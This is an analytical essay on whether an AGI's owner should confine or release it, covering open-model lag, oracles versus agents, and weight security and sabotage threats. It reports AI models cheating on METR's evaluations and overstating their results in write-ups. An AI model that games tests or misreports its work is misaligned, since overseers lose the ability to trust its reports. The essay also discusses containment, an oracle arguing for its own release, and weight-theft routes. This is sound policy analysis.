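| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall scores | 93 days |

These figures mean that today's follower performs about as well as the leader did that many months ago. We can't infer from them when the follower will reach the leader's present level, which could take longer if the leader is speeding up.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap grows from four months to six. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

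All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. An owner confining a much better system would be further ahead than they show, but it would have trouble knowing how far, since its rivals may be confining systems too. Opinion isn't a reliable substitute for measurement. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how people in Washington keep talking as if China were about to catch up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put it behind.

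Single abilities can spread much faster than the averages suggest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) within weeks of Fable 5's release. But even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

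Hacking skills spread quickly too, though less completely. One of the two institutes' tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Only four public models, all closed, had finished it before K3 did in July. K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best two succeeded in six and seven.

### What the owner would lose anyway

An owner that releases nothing can still leak knowledge through employees who change jobs or talk to friends at other labs. Someone may also steal the weights. Higher pay helps keep employees. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leader can also get ideas from its rivals by hiring their staff and reading what they publish.

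Independent discovery is harder to prevent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. OpenAI could hardly have copied the withheld Mythos Preview in time, since a training run alone can take about three months. So withholding the model did little to preserve whatever lead Anthropic had over OpenAI in hacking ability.

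Withholding seems to gain an owner more time against weaker rivals. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and reported that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine because of better defences against distillation and tighter US rules on renting chips. If that forecast is right, the two changes together would add at least three months to the lead, with an unknown part of that coming from the defences against distillation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants stronger defences, concedes that benchmark scores can't show which abilities Chinese labs copied and which they developed themselves.

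The owner's closest rival matters most because the lead ends when that rival catches up. Suppose, using the invented figures from the worked example, that the rival will match the system in three months whatever the owner does. Keeping the system confined is worth 2.5 × 3 − 4 = 3.5, and releasing it is worth 6 × 3 − 10 = 8. Release remains the better choice unless it helps the rival catch up more than about three weeks sooner.

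A close rival would probably gain little from distilling a released AGI, because it already has most of what distillation could teach it. But it also has the computers to make good use of the AGI as a researcher, and a large enough boost to its research could easily save it three weeks. I expect release to cut the owner's lead only slightly for today's models, but not for a system that did most of the work of improving AI, which is also when the lead is worth most.

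### How release can add to a lead

Selling access to a model helps pay for computing power, which Epoch AI considers the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that gave up its sales to protect its best model might, after a year or two, be unable to afford to train the next one. This doesn't apply to a state that pays for everything out of taxes, and serving customers does take chips away from research.

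Users also supply data. Xiaomi launched a model with a free trial, saved developers' sessions with it, and replayed them through Claude to make training material. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect those sessions. If so, Xiaomi valued real users' problems enough to offer a model for free to get them. The owner of an AGI could also learn from its customers' problems if their contracts allowed it, though a system that can invent its own practice problems might need theirs less.

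I'm less convinced that customers would stay once a rival had something nearly as good. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Heavy users can also switch quickly. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

The record since 2023 suggests that companies can sell access to their models and still stay ahead. The leading American companies have sold access to most of their best models throughout that time, and Chinese developers have copied from them on a large scale since at least late 2024. Yet every model at the front of Epoch AI's index has been American. US limits on chip exports to China probably explain some of this lead, and nobody knows how large it would be if the companies had sold nothing.

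### Which steps put most of the lead at risk

The order below is a judgement based on this evidence, from least to most at risk.

| Step | What rivals can gain | How much of the lead is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No outside contact | Whatever staff reveal | Very little beyond normal decay |
| Questions and answers only | Clues from any results the owner publishes | Little |
| Internal deployment | The same, with more staff who could talk or leave | Little to moderate |
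| Restricted access | Reports from approved users, and perhaps some of their transcripts | Moderate |
| Public paid service | Answers to distil and a research assistant | Substantial, partly offset by revenue |
| Free action on the internet | Perhaps only what they can observe, perhaps a copy | Uncertain, possibly all of it |
| Published weights | The whole model, permanently | Nearly all of the lead that comes from the model |

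Published weights come last because the owner is certain to lose its lead. With free action, the owner might lose nothing, or might lose both the lead and the system. An owner with little confidence in its control over the system should rank free action last instead.

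## What a confined system is worth

The value an AGI keeps in confinement depends mostly on the work it does. A mathematical proof is just as valid when it comes out of the box on paper. Trading advice may be worthless by the time someone reads it, because the price has moved.

### Work that needs only answers

The classic confined system is the oracle in *Thinking inside the box*, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied how people could control an oracle. An owner would also want to know how much money an oracle could earn.

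Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected an AGI confined to working as a tool to be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. The essayist Gwern quotes his definitions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Both a "tool" and an "agent" first calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

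A confined system's answers are most useful when the owner can check them without trusting the system. Proofs are the best case, because mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but Lean rejects them. People still have to confirm that the code states the problem they wanted to solve.

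Designs are harder to check. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed quantum circuits better than the best published ones, almost without human help. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), one of them cut the resources needed for the most resource-intensive step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12. People can verify much of a circuit design by calculation, but they have to test a new drug or engine in the real world.

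| Work | What happens after the answer leaves the box | What confinement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Software checks the steps, and people check the statement | Almost nothing |
| Code | Staff test it and install it | Little, if the system can run programs inside the box |
| Drugs and machines | Laboratories and factories build and test them | Little for an owner who has these already |
| Forecasts and long-term investments | People decide over days or months | Little, if staff keep bringing in fresh data |
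| Fast trading | The opportunity has usually gone | Nearly everything |
| Teaching, sales and customer service | Staff have to pass on every message | Nearly everything |

A rough formula shows why the losses differ so much. Suppose the system works on a job for time t, people take time h to read and approve its answer, and the outside world takes time w to do the rest. Confinement then makes the job longer by a factor of

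(t + h + w) / (t + w)

If the system finds a proof in three days and people take another day to check it, the job takes a third longer. If it designs a drug in a month and trials take eight years, a month of staff review makes the whole job only about 1% longer. But if it spots a price gap in a millisecond and the market fills an order in another millisecond, waiting ten seconds for a trader's approval makes the trade take about 5,000 times as long.

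Many jobs require more than one answer from the system. If a programming task takes 1,000 steps and a person spends a minute approving each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. The owner can avoid most of this delay by putting what the system needs inside the box, such as software for testing code or a simulated factory. A person then has to approve only the finished work.

No such arrangement helps with work that consists of talking to large numbers of people. If an employee can read and forward 200 answers a day, a million customers who each ask one question a day would keep 5,000 employees busy, and a system in contact with that many employees is barely confined.

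### Do systems that act win in the end?

Gwern argues that question-answering systems will lose to systems that act, partly for economic reasons. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's trading decisions, no improvement to the AI can make those decisions more than twice as fast. Fast-trading firms therefore can't have many people overseeing trades. That makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong, as happened at Knight Capital, whose automated trading ran up large losses before anyone stopped it.

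The overseer also becomes less useful as the system improves. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team, and at first strong human players chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software. It can also answer questions as an oracle does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best oracle.

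An oracle might even recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an oracle for the best plan to reach some goal with the owner's resources. The most effective of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI pursue the goal directly. The owner would then have a reason to open the box that didn't depend on any trickery by the system.

AI companies have been moving toward systems that act, as Gwern predicted. They are doing so because customers want such systems, which makes building them good business, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns about superintelligence.

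Gwern's argument about intelligence is much stronger against an oracle than against a boxed agent. Most of the helpful actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of the input, picking training examples or designing the next network, so a confined system can do them too. It can't collect new data from the world or run experiments there. That limit matters more in biology than in mathematics.

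Another reply is that acting and thinking may not need the same system. If large models trained to predict text supply most of the intelligence, an owner could confine the model and let a simpler program act on its advice. There are also many options between giving advice and acting freely. Trading programs already act faster than anyone can supervise, but their owners tightly restrict which actions they can take.

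The comparison between the best agent and the best oracle also leaves out the harm from mistakes. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) notes that rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. It predicts that people will have fewer chances to intervene as machines become more autonomous. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. An owner with a long lead over competitors can resist that pressure for longer.

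### What the same chips could earn elsewhere

An owner that doesn't give customers access to its AGI can do its own research on the chips that would have served them. One person Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1,000,000 of researchers' pay.

An owner that uses $100,000 of computing for its own research saves $900,000 after paying for the computing. If it sells the same computing to customers for $300,000, it makes $200,000. Selling would be as profitable only if customers paid $1,000,000, ten times what the computing cost.

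Customers might pay that much. A system that can replace expensive AI researchers can probably replace expensive engineers and lawyers too, and customers with no alternative would pay almost as much as it saved them. The interviewee assumed that AI research is a more valuable use of a chip than anything customers would do with it. This is more likely to be true when several companies sell similar systems, because competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing.

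The tenfold saving also applies only to work the owner already pays researchers to do. Suppose an owner spends $1 billion a year on researchers and has $20 billion of computing to use each year. At the interviewee's rate, replacing every researcher would take $100 million of that computing, or 0.5%. The owner could use the rest for additional research, but this is research it hadn't thought worth paying people for, so it is probably worth less per dollar. Much of it would need chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. So the trade-off is a good reason for a company with few spare chips not to sell access, but a much weaker one for a company with plenty.

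Either way, the trade-off is a reason to use the system in-house but not to confine it, since the owner frees just as many chips if the system can access the company's whole network.

### What unreleased models have produced

Mathematics offers the best public evidence of what a system can do before its owner releases it. In August 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems, including one about quantum games. On 1 September, OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of mathematics problems, using millions of dollars of computing, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later.

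Anthropic had a similar success that month with an unreleased version of Claude. Staff asked the model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The model failed, but Anthropic reported that its attempt had raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the day after he published it. His announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, so it may or may not have been an unreleased model. Released models can also do work of this kind. In July, Alpöge used one, Claude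 Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.

An outside start-up, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data exponentially faster than ordinary computers on most inputs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how PSI ran copies of the model inside its own research system, which had a complete proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted it. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, citing TechCrunch, identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.2. PSI kept the result secret until Anthropic was close to releasing the model.

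PSI did its work with restricted access to the model, and Anthropic would have lost that work if it had confined the model completely. Anthropic might have found the proof anyway, but PSI had built the research system and thought of using it on this problem. Outsiders can find uses that an owner's staff miss or don't have time to try.

None of these results shows that the models were in a box. The models probably could have produced the proofs in one, though, since a system can do mathematics with a library of papers, a proof checker and enough computing power.

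The results also don't show that a boxed system would make much money. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving Navier–Stokes, which is less than OpenAI spent trying to solve that and other problems. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that the theorem he had conjectured rules out speed-ups that most experts didn't expect to exist. A company gains prestige from such results only by announcing them. Other findings, such as weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, may be worth more to their owner as secrets.

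A boxed AGI may also produce more than its owner's staff can absorb. When Alpöge asked Claude to explain the Riemann proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" Mathematicians can trust the proof without reading those pages because Lean has checked it, but nobody has a checker like that for a business strategy or a military plan.

### Can a confined system build its successor?

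Confining a system could be far more profitable if it does AI research rather than mathematics, because the owner's in-house gain could rise well above the worked example's break-even point of 3 a month. But the system would need a large box containing thousands of chips and the owner's most valuable code, and isolating all of this from the internet also has costs.

In the most direct test so far, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, could each spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement,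 and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the technique, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated so often that METR couldn't get a reliable figure. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). The owner of a model that cheats on tests and overstates its results couldn't rely on it to do research unsupervised,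 and would have to pay people to check its work.

METR's November 2026 report describes much faster progress. Time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the trend continued for another year, the longest horizon would reach 270 hours, almost seven working weeks.

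These findings are compatible because a model can try thousands of changes to a program when it has a clear score to improve, but a researcher also has to decide which idea deserves months of work and notice when a promising result is wrong. In late 2026, an owner can probably get a great deal of research engineering from an in-house system while the owner's staff still choose the direction. Epoch AI and METR based these figures on models the public can use, so the best unreleased systems may be further along. Because abilities are growing quickly, an owner who finds today's in-house gains too small to justify confinement could decide differently a year later.

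### The value of wide use

Economists who expect most of AI's value to come from wide use can point to current spending. Rich countries spend roughly 3% of their national income on research and development, while employees' pay for all kinds of work comes to about half. An AGI that did only research would therefore miss most of the work that people currently pay for. Sotala and Yampolskiy, writing about risk, argue that companies automate a job when a machine does it more cheaply or better, and that an AGI could learn many jobs without costly redesign. They expect that it will eventually make economic sense to automate nearly all jobs.

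The owner could earn money this way without selling access. It could start its own law firm, software company and call centre, and staff them with copies of its AGI. But the copies would have to deal with clients and use other companies' systems, so the owner would be releasing the AGI to act. If the owner had people relay every message, it would need so many employees that it would lose much of the saving.

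The amount societies spend on research is an imperfect guide to its value. Most of the benefit from a new idea usually goes to people other than its inventor, and one good idea can improve work across the economy. An AGI owner that keeps discoveries in-house gets only the share of the benefit it can capture by using or selling them itself. AI research may be an exception, because a better model improves all the owner's later work, including the search for an even better model. The case for wide use is therefore strongest for an AGI that does ordinary jobs well but speeds up AI research only a little.

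The value of a confined system also depends on what its owner already has. A drug company with its own laboratories can turn the system's designs into medicines, and would have to wait for clinical trials even if it released the system. A state can use a confined system to analyse intelligence or design weapons. An AI developer with plenty of other income can use one to write code and test research ideas. These owners might get most of the value in such work that they would get from a released system, at least for a year or two. A start-up with no laboratories or other products would get a much smaller share, as would a high-speed trading firm or a company that planned to sell AI labour to the whole economy.

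## Physical security against thieves, insiders and saboteurs

A confined AGI keeps its owner ahead only while nobody else can steal or break it. The owner therefore has to keep people away from the system, which is half of what the fourth premise requires. These people include thieves who want the weights, some of the owner's own employees, and saboteurs who might burn down the building.

### Who would attack, and what they would want

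An attacker may want a copy of the system, control over it, or its destruction. Criminals would mostly want a copy to sell or hold for ransom. A rival company would want one too, but might settle for learning how the owner trained the model. Employees already have access that outsiders would have to gain, and they may misuse it for money, under threat, or because they think the owner shouldn't have such a system to itself.

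A foreign intelligence service might want to copy the weights, plant a hidden flaw that it could use in a war, or wreck the computers so that the owner gets no further ahead. Theft leaves the owner with a working system but ends the owner's monopoly. A hidden flaw is arguably worse, since the owner may go on trusting the system for years.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong defences in one area don't make up for weak ones elsewhere, because a thief who can't get past the guards will look for a forgotten copy of the weights on another server. RAND also noted that at least one of the most capable models of the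 time, and arguably two, had already been permanently leaked.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels according to the type of attacker each should stop. The budgets below come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget and time | Main measures it adds |
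|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | $1,000, several days | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000, several weeks | Guarded data centres, weights only on servers, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million, several months | Few people with access, software that makes copying the weights hard, checks on suppliers, an insider-threat programme |
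| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | $10 million, a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect data in use, vetted investors, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | $1 billion, several years | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

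The gap between SL4 and SL5 is larger than it looks. The leading states can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve the kind SL5 is meant to stop for a handful of targets. An AGI that gave its owner a large lead would surely be one of those targets.

SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. That calculation is wrong if one employee has the keys to several layers, which is partly why insiders are such a worry.

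The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

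That conclusion favours confinement. A public service has to stay online, so its weights can't sit on an isolated network. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, lists as an open question whether a model can answer queries at all under SL5, the top level. An owner with no customers can disconnect the model from the internet, and so has a much better chance of reaching that level.

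### How a secure site would hold the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard the task force published in March 2026, describes "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only computers that need the weights are in an enclave, and they run only code that staff have tested and signed. People enter the secure area through small chambers that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Nobody works there alone, and shielding stops the equipment from leaking radio signals that a spy could read.

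A physical limit on outgoing data is probably the most useful security feature for a boxed AGI. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only cable out of the enclave carries one megabit per second. A thief using the cable's full capacity would need 185 days to copy the weights. Yet the same cable could carry about 20,000 words every second, far more than the owner's staff could read. A service with millions of customers would need a much faster connection, which would make its weights easier to steal.

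RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The draft standard could cause some of that harm. Under its rules, a company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make such training infeasible.

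Even in a perfectly secure building, the hardware can be vulnerable. Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short of SL5. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project built from existing parts could install Chinese sabotage tools along with its servers, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. An owner can inspect components and buy from several suppliers, but can't make everything itself.

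### Insiders and the knowledge in their heads

Most of RAND's specialists saw insiders as a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of a leading company's staff secretly work for a foreign state or under pressure from one, roughly the rate among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. If that rate applied to each person independently, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 20 would have about a 10% chance. In practice the rate would probably rise as the group shrank, because a foreign intelligence service would put more effort into each remaining person.

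Limiting access to the weights does little to protect the knowledge used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how owners could protect training techniques and design know-how, which are held in code, messages and people's memories. Dean supposes that a spy would have to smuggle out 2 terabytes a month to steal the weights but only a kilobyte to steal an important idea. An employee could memorise a kilobyte. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

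The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their job requires. At the top levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to involve separate shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They also expect it to hurt productivity more than protecting only the weights would, since researchers make progress partly by talking to each other.

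An AGI could ease this conflict. If it did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the whole design. In Dean's scenario, the leading company cuts the number of employees with access to its recent secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. But the owner would be replacing people it no longer trusts with an AGI that, if misaligned, would itself be an insider threat.

### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

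In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and thought Google might be at SL3. A month later, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun some SL4 work, and that others were much lower. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, also gives a range of SL2 to SL3. Companies don't publish their level, so these are informed guesses by people who probably share sources.

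AI companies' published security commitments were modest in 2025, when Nevo, who had led the RAND work on the SL scale, reviewed them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework committed it to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The companies' actual defences may be stronger than what they have promised.

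By 2026 the leading companies were at least preparing for the top level. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges help from OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head. The task force wants companies, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That target implies that an owner who built an AGI today would have to confine it behind weaker defences than the scale calls for.

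### What the highest level would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions". Presumably much of that would be spent on any large data centre, so the security itself adds less, but he gives no separate figure for it. He wants the government to own the buildings and run them with private partners. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) supports a government role on the grounds that companies can't by themselves provide secure locations or the counterintelligence needed to catch foreign agents.

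Dean allows about 12 months to go from SL3 to SL5, but only with top-priority government help and AI systems that are better at security than people. The forum post allows five years of research and development. An owner that starts only once it has an AGI may also pay more. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the outset, and that some cannot be added later.

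Lost productivity may matter more than the construction cost. Thiergart thinks compartmentalisation as strict as in secret US government programmes would slow an AI company too much for it to compete. Government security clearances take too long, many of the best engineers aren't US citizens, and few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert.

A rough calculation can compare these costs with the value of a lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An owner whose algorithms are eight months ahead can therefore do with one gigawatt of data centres what a rival needs two gigawatts to do. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives a cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the rival would have to spend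 another $50 billion to keep up. For an owner with one gigawatt and a lead of m months, the lead is worth

$50 billion × (2^(m/8) − 1)

As an invented example, suppose that top-level security costs an extra $10 billion and stops all theft, and that a theft would wipe out the lead. The security is worth buying if the chance of theft without it is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing the $50 billion lead is an expected loss of $10 billion.

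If the security also slowed the owner's research by a quarter, the owner would make nine months of progress in a year while the rival made twelve, so the lead would shrink from eight months to five. A five-month lead is worth about $27 billion, or $17 billion after paying for the security. The owner would do better with weaker security unless the chance of theft was above about 66%. The slowdown would cost $23 billion, more than twice as much as the security itself.

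Waiting for a secure building would add to this. Phillips Robins et al. estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre over $500 million during its life. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion.

An AGI's chance of being stolen could easily be above 66%. In anonymous polls at security workshops, Dean found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The calculation also bases the lead's value only on the chips it saves. If the AGI sped up its owner's research, the lead would grow and be worth far more, giving the owner a stronger reason to accept the slowdown.

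Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security, because most of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people and a company that spends more than its competitors falls behind them. This explains the modest commitments in 2025 well. It applies less to an owner whose whole plan is to be the only one with an AGI, since a single theft would destroy most of the plan's value. But that owner would still face competitive pressure, which is strongest when the lead is only a few months.

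### Why confinement attracts attack

Rivals can't distill a confined AGI or pay to use it, so a rival that wants to catch up has more reason to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of SL5 security to be a company close to automating AI research. At that point, foreign states have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop anyone else from having it.

Secrecy adds to the danger because outsiders can see the owner buying chips and hiring guards but can't tell what the system does, and a nervous government may assume the worst. A released system's uses are visible to everyone, and foreign companies and ministries that depend on it have some reason to want it to keep running.

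A confined system may also be easier to destroy. The owner keeps few copies in few places to prevent theft, so a saboteur would have to hit fewer targets. An owner can reduce this risk by storing an encrypted backup in a distant vault, but that adds another copy to guard. The backup preserves only the weights, so the owner would still need working chips to run the AGI.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

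States began hitting data centres with drones in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes cut power and set off sprinklers, which did further damage. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

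On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv that belonged to the hosting company MiroHost. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One of them, in Kaluga, covers 1.4 million square feet and has more than 3,800 server racks. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that several of its sections went completely out of service. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A few days later, Ukraine struck a data centre that Russia's biggest bank was building.

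The harm to customers depended heavily on backups. Amazon concluded in September that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers had recovered from copies elsewhere. MiroHost had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and only about one customer in 20 was affected. Stokel-Walker reports both cases in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article. An AGI's owner could copy MiroHost's approach only by building a second secure site.

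Most security standards for data centres deal with intruders, but guards and locks don't stop drones. Owners can put screens around generators and cooling equipment, but aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission. Burying a site or adding air defences is expensive, and Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably stop a long series of cheap drone attacks or protect the power supply. A private owner would have to depend on its government for much of this defence.

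All these attacks took place during wars, and most of the damaged sites ran ordinary services such as banking apps and email. The attacks prove that a state can disable a large data centre for months with cheap weapons, but they are much weaker evidence that a state would bomb an AI company in peacetime to stop it from getting ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would attack for that reason. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that builds a superintelligence can dominate its rivals if it keeps control, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could hack into it and quietly spoil a training run, or bomb the data centre. Since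 every state knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. They apply it to a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather the best researchers and chips in a desert compound. Satellites could easily find the compound, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that China would respond before the project finished. The argument for confinement puts the owner in much the same position, with a guarded building and the hope of a decisive lead.

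One objection to MAIM is that rivals may not know when to act. A state retaliates against a nuclear attack after it has unmistakably happened, but a state that relies on MAIM has to strike before the dangerous system exists, based on a guess about what is happening inside a building. It can count the cooling towers, but it can't see that a new training method has just made the model far better at research. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about data centres and clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, but rivals may well refuse to provide either.

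Sabotage may also achieve little. If the weights survive in a vault, the owner needs only new chips, and a spoiled training run can start again. Thiergart worries, however, that if sabotage came just as AI research was becoming automated, a delay of weeks or months might make the victim lose the race permanently. She admits that nobody knows how long recovery would take.

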